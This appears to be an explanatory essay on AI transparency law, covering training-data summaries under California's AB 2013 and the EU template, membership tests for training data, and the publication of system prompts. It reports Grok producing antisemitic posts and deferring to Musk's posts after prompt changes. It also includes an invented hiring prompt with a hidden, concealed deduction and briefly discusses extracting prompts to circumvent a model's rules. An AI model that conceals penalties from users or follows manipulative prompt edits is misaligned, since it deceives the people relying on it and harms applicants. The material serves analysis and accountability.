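The case for a label is stronger for training data, because the data does change how the product behaves. Among the groups supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a Stanford study that found child sexual abuse material in well-known image datasets. AI researchers who filed a brief with the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, warn that undisclosed data can hide personal information and "benchmark contamination" (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). Contamination means that a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, which inflates its scores. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that removing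 certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so.

These are good reasons to want more information about training data, but AB 2013 would provide only some of it. A reader can check whether researchers have found abuse material in a dataset if the summary names it, but not if the summary only mentions "public images". Detecting contamination normally requires searching the data itself, which the law doesn't make possible.

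The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a more limited argument. The institute supports relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public, and argues that xAI has shown no undue burden on its speech. Its position implies, in answer to Forrest's question, that the state may require accurate facts about a product on sale if the requirement serves the public's interest in knowing them and doesn't burden the company too heavily. The climate ruling suggests two further limits: the facts should concern the company's own operations, and the company should not have to take a position. Under those limits, a state could require a developer to disclose when it collected its data, but probably not to give its opinion of its critics.

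### What a ruling could mean for other disclosures

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that Bernal did not declare the law constitutional. Even if the Ninth Circuit upholds his ruling, xAI can still win at trial with more evidence. The appeals court's reasoning could nonetheless affect many other cases, because it would bind federal trial courts in nine western states. Simpson (2026) writes in *xAI v. Bonta* that the litigation could invalidate or at least "defang" transparency laws across the country. xAI is also suing Colorado over its AI law.

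No court has decided whether a state can make companies publish their system prompts. The consequences below are therefore inferences from the arguments in this case:

| Ninth Circuit's reasoning | Laws on training data | Laws on system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial speech under *Zauderer* | States could require factual summaries with a modest justification | A duty to post the existing text would have a good chance of surviving |
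| Commercial speech under intermediate scrutiny | States would need evidence that the detail helps users | The same, including evidence that users need the full text and not a summary |
| Not commercial speech | Public summaries would probably fail | A duty to publish would probably fail too |
| Likely taking of trade secrets | States would need exemptions or would have to pay | Companies could try to withhold any prompt they had kept secret |
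| xAI's evidence is too thin | The law stays in force and the main questions stay open | Little guidance |

*X Corp. v. Bonta* offers some support for requiring companies to publish system prompts. The Ninth Circuit said that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies are not. A system prompt is also an existing document about how a product works, so the company could post it without writing anything new. A law that made the company explain its prompt's instructions on abortion or immigration would be much more like the law that failed in *X Corp.* Companies could answer that a prompt, unlike terms of service, is not an offer to customers, and that its instructions on politics are themselves editorial opinions.

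If the court rejects the commercial-speech argument, states could still require companies to report to a regulator. xAI distinguishes AB 2013 from the Oregon law in *Stolfi*, under which drug companies report to a state agency that publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. xAI would find it harder to use that distinction against a similar AI law. The agency could decide which details to withhold, but the public would then depend on its diligence.

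The Supreme Court could change this. In July 2026, it had a pending request to suspend *Stolfi*, the decision Bernal relied on most. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that two 2019 Ninth Circuit decisions would support AB 2013 even without *Stolfi*.

### The European alternative

The EU made most of these choices before developers had to publish anything. In its template, the Commission balanced detail against trade secrets separately for each kind of source, so the engineering publisher's name would stay secret in Europe but perhaps not in California.

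The fixed form makes it clearer to developers what they must disclose, but it applies the same compromise to everyone. Developers can withhold the names of licensors even when newspapers have already reported the deals, and they must list domains even if their choice of websites is their most valuable secret. They can contest the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The European form could also weaken trade-secret claims in California. Information that a company has published on its website is no longer secret, even if a foreign law required the company to publish it. Once xAI has listed the main domains it crawled for a model it sells in Europe, it would struggle to argue in an American court that naming the same domains would destroy a trade secret.

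## Judging whether a training-data disclosure is adequate and true

The EU form is public, so anyone can check whether a developer has answered every question on it. Checking whether the answers are true is much harder, because only the developer has the records. A summary that answers every question can still be false, or true but too vague to use.

### Grading a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the EU template into a checklist of 242 items. Thirty of them concern the document as a whole, such as whether it has a version number, and the rest follow the template's own sections. Each item measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The grading works as follows:

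1. The grader gives an item 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable.
2. She multiplies this by the item's weight, which ranges from 1 to 25. The date on which the model entered the EU market has a weight of 1, and the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25.
3. She leaves out items that don't apply. A developer that used no crawlers loses nothing for failing to name any.
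4. She combines the points into percentages for each quality, each section and the whole document, then converts the overall percentages into letter grades.

One example is the list of crawled domains in the summary for Bielik, a language model from the Polish project SpeakLeash. Four items, each with a weight of 25, cover whether the list is present, accurate, easy to access and readable. For the first item, a proper list earns 25 points, a partial one 12.5 and no list 0.

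Bielik's published percentages imply that it got 0 on all four. Its completeness score for crawled data was 81.5%, or 110 points out of 135, and the missing 25 points were for the list. Adding the other three transparency qualities brings the section's score to 310 points out of 370, or 83.8%. A proper list would have raised this to 97.3%. Bielik also lost 50 of the section's 103 usefulness points because of the omission, which left it with 51.5%.

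The paper describes the overall score as a plain average of the section scores, but its published totals don't match this. Bielik's six usefulness scores average 83.5%, which would earn a B+, while the paper reports 71.1%, a C+. The published figure fits a different method, dividing the total points earned by the total points available. That method gives more influence to sections with many heavily weighted items, especially the one on crawling.

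Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and graded the five documents they found:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
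| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The good grades therefore come from a few smaller developers that published early, and provide little evidence of how well the largest companies would do.

Microsoft got its low grade for a "data summary" that resembled the template, but the company never called the document its legally required summary. No such summary was due until August 2027, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024. The document was still poor. One answer to the template's questions about data sources was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

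### What a grade measures

A developer can get a high grade for filling in the template well without revealing much. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness because it reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. A photographer reading its summary couldn't tell whether her agency had licensed her pictures to the company.

A disclosure can also score low because of a layout mistake. Hugging Face named the models that generated its synthetic data, but it put the names in the wrong field and omitted the correct field. It scored 60% for transparency in that section and 0% for usefulness, although anyone reading the page would have found the names.

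The grades also depend on choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. Blankvoort and colleagues set the weights by their own judgment of what matters, without consulting copyright holders or developers. They counted optional fields as compulsory to reward developers that volunteer more, so a summary can meet every legal requirement and still lose points. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores with her. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if they had scored separately. Two people did score separately for the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they disagreed on about one indicator in ten. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, funded the work and employs one of the three authors.

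Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and published every weight, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the scores. They also asked the four developers of labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team replied, and it accepted the faults the researchers had found.

For most purposes, the section scores are more helpful than the overall grade. A website owner can look at the section on crawling, and someone worried about her chats can look at the one on user data.

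The template may also be too weak a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) criticises the final template for requiring less detail than journalists and the creative industries had requested. A summary could therefore earn an A on this checklist and still lack the detail they wanted.

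### Summaries from the largest developers

By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. Most got about a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. The January grades were much higher, but most of the later summaries came from different developers, so the lower grades don't show that summaries got worse.

Many faults concerned web data, including the missing Common Crawl versions and crawled domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, but Anthropic's summary lists no domains, so a reader can't tell from it whether Reddit was crawled. The lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

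Some answers committed the developer to very little. Anthropic stated in its summary that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which doesn't tell readers when collection of the rest ended. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, which would be true even if it never used the method. A reader can identify such answers by asking what would make them false.

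Other answers are definite but uninformative. Google's documentation, as quoted by Open Future, lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data and user data among its training data. Those are the template's own categories, and almost any large developer could publish the same sentence. Mistral's documentation was just as short, but it disclosed that the company had trained on conversations from its Le Chat assistant, which is information a Le Chat user can act on.

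Researchers also had trouble finding the documents and working out which models they covered. The lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Google used one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed important differences between related models. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host every summary on one website, which would make them much easier to find and compare.

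The lab judged that 20 further models should have had summaries but didn't, a count that depends partly on how the law is interpreted. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if Sol is only a modest modification of Luna, it may not need its own. The shortage of Chinese summaries is harder to explain that way. The lab found only one, from MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models. Maynard collected summaries separately in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and concluded that the exercise was more informative about the state of the regulation than about the models.

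In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, the office also contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored its informal questions. If a company doesn't answer a formal request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

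Virkkunen said the EU was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026). The Commission did not appear to have fined anyone over a summary by early December. Its capacity is limited, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

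### Is the summary true?

The checklist includes a score for correctness, but graders can't verify most of a developer's answers. Bria AI got full marks for correctness in every section on data sources, yet the paper describes no check against the company's private data. A false answer that was clear and consistent with the company's other documents could have scored just as well.

Outsiders can catch some errors by checking a summary against their own records. For example, a summary might list March 2025 as the end of crawling, while a website's logs show the same crawler visiting in June. The logs alone don't prove that the summary is false, because the crawler might have visited for another purpose, such as a search product. But the website's owner can ask the developer about the visit, or raise it through the complaint tool that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched.

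### Testing the model for a particular text

A membership test tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so a model should predict a text from its training data slightly better than a similar text that wasn't included.

Suppose the novelist wants to test her first chapter. She feeds it to the model and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p₁* to *pₙ*, the average loss is:

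L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A low loss means the model predicted the chapter well. But a chapter full of clichés has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it, so she also measures the loss on a second model she knows never saw the chapter. Suppose the loss is 2.9 on the tested model and 3.1 on the second. The difference of 0.2 might come from training on her chapter, or the tested model might be better at predicting fiction. To find out, she measures the same difference on similar chapters that neither model has seen, and sets her threshold above nearly all of these differences.

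The test can flag a text that the developer never used, or miss one that the developer did use. Suppose it flags 5% of unused books and 15% of used ones, and a publisher tests 10,000 books, of which the developer used 1,000. The test correctly flags 150 books and wrongly flags 450, so three-quarters of its flags are wrong. It also misses 850 of the books the developer used, so a negative result is almost no evidence that a book wasn't used.

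These rates are invented, but real tests often do worse. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues ran five membership tests on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data is public. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Developers train on so much text, and usually repeat each document so few times, that a single document has little effect on the model. Duan and colleagues also found that some earlier successful tests could have worked by telling old writing from new, because researchers had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts outside it.

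Such a test is difficult to use in court. To measure how often it wrongly identifies a text as training data, a claimant needs texts that closely resemble hers and that she knows the developer did not use. Without a full list of the training data, she can seldom be sure of this. Many companies also don't provide the token probabilities that the test requires.

Extraction gives much stronger evidence when it works, because chance can't plausibly explain a model reproducing a long, distinctive passage. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was about 0.13%. Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in the copyright case over Meta's use of books, so failing to extract a book doesn't show that the developer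 left it out. A successful extraction also doesn't identify the source. The model may have learned a famous passage from reviews and fan sites, so the result might not contradict a summary that lists no books.

The novelist could make future tests more reliable by planting a trap. She writes 1,000 similar nonsense sentences, chooses one at random and hides it on her website. Later she measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the page, the published sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest loss. She therefore knows the rate of false accusations without needing a list of the training data. However, a model may not learn a sentence that appears only once in its training data. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and couldn't detect medium-length traps repeated 100 times. Longer traps repeated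 about 1,000 times left a detectable signal, but a developer that removes duplicate text would probably delete most of the copies.

Large publishers have an option that the novelist with one chapter doesn't, because a weak test becomes more useful over many texts. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 published articles and 10,000 comparable ones that it never released. If a test flags 6% of the published articles and 5% of the others, the difference is 100 articles, about three times what chance would typically produce. That would be good evidence that the developer used some of the newspaper's archive, though it wouldn't show which articles. The two sets have to be comparable, and rejected articles might differ from published ones in quality or style.

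### Disclosure in a lawsuit

A court can get closer to the truth than any outside test because it can order a developer to search its records and hand over what it finds. In American lawsuits this happens through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents, question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to intervene if the other side withholds something. Even under a judge's supervision, the developer can still control the machines on which others examine its data. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the newspaper's experts were allowed to search the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the search results and that the experts had to repeat much of their work. OpenAI disputed this account.

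A list that a developer produces in a lawsuit may also be incomplete. In September 2026, a California federal judge doubted that Meta had identified every magazine it used to train its AI, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta had disclosed nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge told its lawyer that such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me".

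A single monthly magazine would publish 204 issues in that time, so the judge's doubt is understandable, but it isn't a finding that Meta hid anything. A company that trained on scattered articles from the web might have no record of which issues they came from, and a search for magazine titles could miss text stored without those titles. The judge could ask how Meta searched and order it to search again.

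The plaintiffs had reasons to check Meta's list, lawyers to challenge it and a judge who could demand an explanation. A public summary usually gets no such scrutiny. But discovery is slow, covers only what is relevant to the case and often produces material that stays confidential. A settlement can end discovery before anyone outside the case learns much, and the novelist would have to sue before she could use it.

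### Inspection by a regulator

A regulator could check a summary without each author having to sue. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a developer for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which makes a careless answer to the AI Office riskier than a vague sentence on a website.

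An inspector with access to the data wouldn't have to read trillions of tokens to find a missing source. If that source supplied a share *p* of the documents, the probability that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one from a source that supplied one document in a thousand. An inspector looking for one particular chapter should search for it directly, because a sample would almost certainly miss it.

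Sampling works only if the developer hands over all its data. A developer that wanted to hide a pirated library could leave it out of the copy it gave the inspector. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a partial remedy in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. The inspector then repeats a few short stretches of training with the recorded data and checks whether each one produces the next saved copy. If the developer swapped in different data, the results won't match. The method could still miss a small addition, and it requires good records and a lot of computing power.

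The AI Office doesn't plan anything so thorough. It checks only that developers have filled in the template correctly, and it won't settle copyright disputes. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that copyright holders will still have to prove in national courts that a developer used their work. A summary that reveals only the broad sources won't help them much with this.

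The Office's new tool for whistleblowers may be more effective than formal inspections. An engineer who loaded a pirated library into the training data would know that a summary is false if it doesn't mention the library, and she could tell a small team of inspectors exactly which records to request.

### Do lists of contents hide what matters?

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a detailed and accurate list of training data wouldn't be enough to hold developers to account. A list shows what a developer included but not why, and the reasons determine whose writing the model learns from and whose interests the developer protects. In his example, outsiders don't know how a developer's web crawler finds pages or decides which to collect first, and research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites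 run by institutions.

Orr also argues that documentation makes the process look tidier than it was. Teams improvise as they assemble datasets, then describe the result as if they had followed a plan. Readers can't see where the teams might have chosen differently, so they can't easily object.

The argument is weaker for copyright holders than for people concerned about bias. The novelist mainly needs to know whether the developer used her chapter, where it got the copy and when. She can seek payment or ask the developer to exclude the chapter next time without knowing why the developer wanted it. The reasons matter if she sues, because American courts can award far more for wilful infringement. Her case is stronger if internal messages show that staff chose a pirate site after deciding that licences cost too much. She would usually get such messages through discovery, and no company would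 put them in a public summary.

A list of sources can leave out the step that matters most to a researcher studying bias. C4 is a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, and its creators removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this filter removed text in African American English far more often than text in white-aligned English. This disparity might help explain why models rate the dialect as less professional, but a summary that named only Common Crawl would not have revealed it.

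But Dodge and colleagues found the problem without knowing why the filter's creators chose it, because the filter was public. Orr treats procedures and reasons as closely connected, but a disclosure law would do better to separate them. An outsider can test a list of blocked words, the rule a crawler uses to choose its next page and the instructions given to human raters. A company's account of its reasons is much harder to check and could easily become another of the tidy stories that Orr criticises.

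Separating them would also help in American courts. California's AB 2013 already asks why a developer cleaned its data, which is among the easiest questions for xAI to attack as compelled opinion. Requiring developers to publish the filter itself would be safer on free-speech grounds, because the filter is a fact about how the product was made. But that requirement could be more vulnerable to a trade-secret claim, since a cleaning method that took years to develop is probably worth more to a competitor than the name of a dataset everyone uses.

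## Publishing a system prompt

A deployer can publish its system prompt far more easily than a developer can describe its training data, because the prompt is already written and takes minutes to post. Publishing all the relevant text is harder, because the system prompt is usually only part of the hidden context.

### What a full publication contains

To know what a deployer has told its model, a reader needs:

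- The exact text, including any placeholders that software fills in, such as the date. A paraphrase could turn "never" into "avoid".
- The product, model and settings it applies to. A chatbot may run under one prompt in its phone app and another when web search is on.
- The dates when each version was in use, so that someone who got a strange answer in March can find the March prompt.
- A change log. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, propose recording what changed, when, why and who approved it.
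- Tool descriptions, which explain what the model can search, open or send, and often include rules about when to do so.
- Inserted reminders, which software adds during a conversation, for instance when a filter detects a sensitive topic.
- A statement of what the company has withheld, and why.

Suppose the vendor of the accounting tool posts this prompt:

1. You help recruiters rank applicants for accounting jobs.
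2. Score each CV from 0 to 100 for qualifications and relevant experience.
3. Ignore the applicant's name, sex, age and ethnicity.
4. Give the recruiter a two-sentence reason for each score.

A reader would conclude that the vendor wants the model to judge only qualifications and experience, and to explain its scores. But suppose the vendor left out a fifth line: "Deduct 15 points for any employment gap longer than six months, but do not mention this in the reason." That line would penalise many women who took time off to have children, despite line 3, and the explanations given to recruiters would omit the penalty. The woman in fortieth place might have scored 82 without the deduction and 67 with it. If the applicant in twentieth place scored 78, the woman would have got an interview without the hidden line.

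The vendor could mislead readers without deleting anything from the prompt it publishes. If its software added the fifth line after each CV as a reminder, the vendor could truthfully call the other four lines its complete system prompt. If the vendor also had to state that it was withholding a scoring rule, the applicant would at least know what to ask for.

Even an honest vendor may not have the whole system prompt. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. It answered correctly although he hadn't supplied the date, so OpenAI was evidently adding its own text. Another user extracted what appeared to be that text, which included a default setting for the length of answers. A vendor that builds on such a model can publish only its own instructions, and the model's developer would have to publish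 the rest.

### What the main companies publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. Its archive now has a page for each model, with dated versions. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for example, names the model and the apps and gives the text as of 1 September. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in July, calls Anthropic's transparency about prompts and behaviour policies industry-leading.

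The archive is incomplete. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* index page stated that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to the prompt don't apply to the programming interface. The archive also doesn't cover Claude Code or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office tasks. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that the archive omitted the tool descriptions too. When Willison asked Claude for them, it listed 23 tools.

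The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a real omission similar to the invented one. The prompt for Fable 5 said that the model could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and the newer prompt doesn't mention this, so a reader comparing the two could conclude that Anthropic had dropped the feature. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about it and got a description of detailed rules for ending conversations. According to the model's answer, the rules came from a separate block of text that the software includes when the feature is on. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, so this answer is weaker evidence than a published block would be.

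The part that Anthropic does publish is informative. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 under export controls. Willison recorded that by August, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 told the model to confirm the suspension if asked and give a fair account without personal opinions. Readers could therefore see how Anthropic wanted its model to discuss news about Anthropic. In September, within days of news that two more music publishers were suing it, the company added a long section telling the model not to reproduce song lyrics. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

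Deletions are harder to interpret. Anthropic removed a rule against the words "genuinely" and "honestly" from the prompt for Opus 4.7, and Willison assumed the new model no longer overused them. The rule was back in the prompt for Fable 5.1. A company may delete an instruction because it changed its policy, because training made the instruction unnecessary, or because it moved the text somewhere readers can't see. Readers could tell which if the company published a change log with reasons.

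Published prompts also help companies that build on the same model. In testing, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reports that it largely fixed these and some child-safety problems by updating the prompt for claude.ai. A company that uses Fable 5 through the API doesn't get that prompt, so it may need to write similar instructions, and it can use the published ones as a starting point.

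| Company | Prompts for its chatbot | Other prompts | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each current model, with dated changes | None for Claude Code or Cowork | September to November 2026 |
| xAI | Several Grok prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Text that xAI adds for customers of its programming interface | November 2025; no changes in the six months to May 2026 |
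| OpenAI | None | Prompts for its coding tool, Codex | November 2025 for ChatGPT; April 2026 for Codex |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | Not assessed | November 2025 |

Mistral also publishes the prompts for its coding tool, Vibe, in the tool's source code. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the prompt a company uses with it, because whoever runs the model chooses the prompt. Meta and DeepSeek released open-weight models but did not disclose the prompts they used in their own chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

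### xAI and the Grok prompts

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 included an instruction to avoid sources unflattering to Elon Musk and Donald Trump (VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*). Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He also defended the company's openness: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." xAI had not yet published the prompt, but hadn't stopped Grok from revealing it.

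On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised to stop staff from editing prompts without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

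Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update late on 7 July had reintroduced old instructions into the Grok account, and they stayed live for 16 hours. People could now look for the cause in a published prompt, and Willison's best guess was two of its lines. One of them, which xAI deleted, told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

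Two days after Willison's guess, xAI blamed three other lines, which it had identified by experimenting with the prompt (explanation reproduced in Willison, 2025). One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts instead of refusing. The line about offending people did not appear in the published history, so outsiders had been examining the wrong text.

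The prompt probably wasn't the only cause. Ian Bicking, another programmer, pointed out that a small change to the prompt doesn't make other companies' models produce racist output, which suggests that xAI's training had given Grok weak safeguards.

Publishing the prompt worked better for a different fault that month. The newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its view on controversial questions. On 15 July, xAI acknowledged this and published a new prompt line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Anyone could see the intended fix and check whether the searches stopped.

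In the same week, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a plan costing $300 a month, would not show its prompt. When asked whether it had instructions not to reveal it, the model answered "Yes". This looked like a reversal of Babuschkin's policy, but Willison later added two other possible explanations to *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The website may have failed to display formatting tags in the prompt, or the model may have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. The episode therefore doesn't prove that xAI was hiding anything. xAI could have settled the question by publishing a dated prompt labelled for Grok 4 Heavy.

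By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found that xAI's repository contained prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, two features on X and the programming interface. A January 2026 Ars Technica article, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, quoted the published safety rules, which prohibited sexual content involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The article also reported that xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier.

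The updates then seem to have stopped. On 31 May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated page of statistics about the repository, listed the last change as six months earlier. It is hard to believe that xAI left its prompts unchanged for that long, since it had revised them repeatedly within one week in July 2025. After the July failure, Willison had suggested that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a prompt. Automatic updates would catch a fault like the one on 7 July only if they copied the text that the software actually sends to the model, because the old instructions came from a different part of the code.

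### Prompts and behaviour policies

OpenAI publishes no prompt for ChatGPT, but it publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave, including which instructions should prevail when they conflict. As Neumann and colleagues explain, OpenAI sets some rules that no one can override and some defaults that companies building on its models can change.

A behaviour policy sets out general aims for many products, and a developer may train a model towards those aims without including the document in its conversations. A system prompt applies to one product and may contain instructions too narrow for a behaviour policy. In April 2026, for example, the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex included one never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

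The accounting applicant couldn't learn from the Model Spec whether her vendor penalised career gaps, because OpenAI didn't write the vendor's prompt. Once she had the prompt, the Model Spec could help her judge it. If the developer's policy required honesty towards users, an instruction to hide a deduction from recruiters would appear to conflict with it. When a product misbehaves, a reader with both documents can also start to work out whether the deployer asked for the behaviour or the model departed from what its developer intended. The *AI Safety Index* scores the two kinds of disclosure separately for this or a similar reason, and a company that has published only a policy shouldn't get credit for publishing a prompt.

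### Does publication help attackers?

Someone who knows a chatbot's exact rules can look for wording that gets around them. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that people in the industry have warned of this, but concludes that Anthropic's decision to publish did not significantly increase the threat.

The main reason is that attackers can usually get the prompts anyway. Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* describes a public collection of prompts from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that had about 70,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) by autumn 2026. Some extractions take no skill. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for the prompt in several different ways and got the same text each time. Secrecy therefore mostly affects ordinary users, who don't know where to look or whether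 a leaked copy is genuine.

A deployer should assume that hostile people will read its prompt, and should leave out passwords, access keys, customers' details and any rule that is the only barrier to serious harm. If a hiring tool must never show one applicant another's CV, its software should block access to the file instead of relying on an instruction to the model to keep it private. Anthropic's rule on lyrics can still work after it is published. It allows songs and poems first published before 1929 but requires Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's claim, so reading the rule doesn't give a user an easy way around it.

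Publishing a system prompt can help attackers even if the prompt also leaks, because leaks can be incomplete or late and an official text saves attackers the work of checking them. A few details, such as the exact phrases that trigger a fraud check, may stop being useful once everyone knows them. A company can withhold those lines and mark where they were, so readers can still examine the rest.

### Trade secrets, gaming and length

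A prompt can be commercially valuable. OpenAI built study mode largely by writing instructions with teachers and education specialists, so a competitor with the prompt could copy much of the feature. For a small vendor with no model of its own, the prompt may be most of the product. In 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tricked OpenEvidence's system into revealing its prompt.

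But a company will struggle to claim a trade secret in text that anyone can get by asking its product. Large developers also have much less to lose than small vendors, because a competitor that copies Claude's prompt still lacks the model. xAI licensed its prompts for reuse, provided that anyone distributing a modified version shared it on the same terms. The trade-secret objection is therefore strongest for specialised products, but their vendors could still publish the rules that affect people, such as the deduction for career gaps, and withhold worked examples or formatting instructions that took effort to develop.

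Gaming is a more serious problem for the accounting tool than for a general chatbot. Once applicants know that the tool deducts 15 points for a gap of more than six months, some will stretch the dates of their previous jobs, and an honest applicant could then do worse than before. The employer can verify dates, however. Gaming is also no objection to publishing a rule that rewards a real qualification, because an applicant who reads that the tool gives points for an accounting certificate and then earns one has done what the employer wanted. If a rule stops working as soon as applicants know it, the employer should ask whether it ever measured ability. Secrecy also doesn't prevent gaming by applicants who can find a leaked prompt or pay a consultant who has one.

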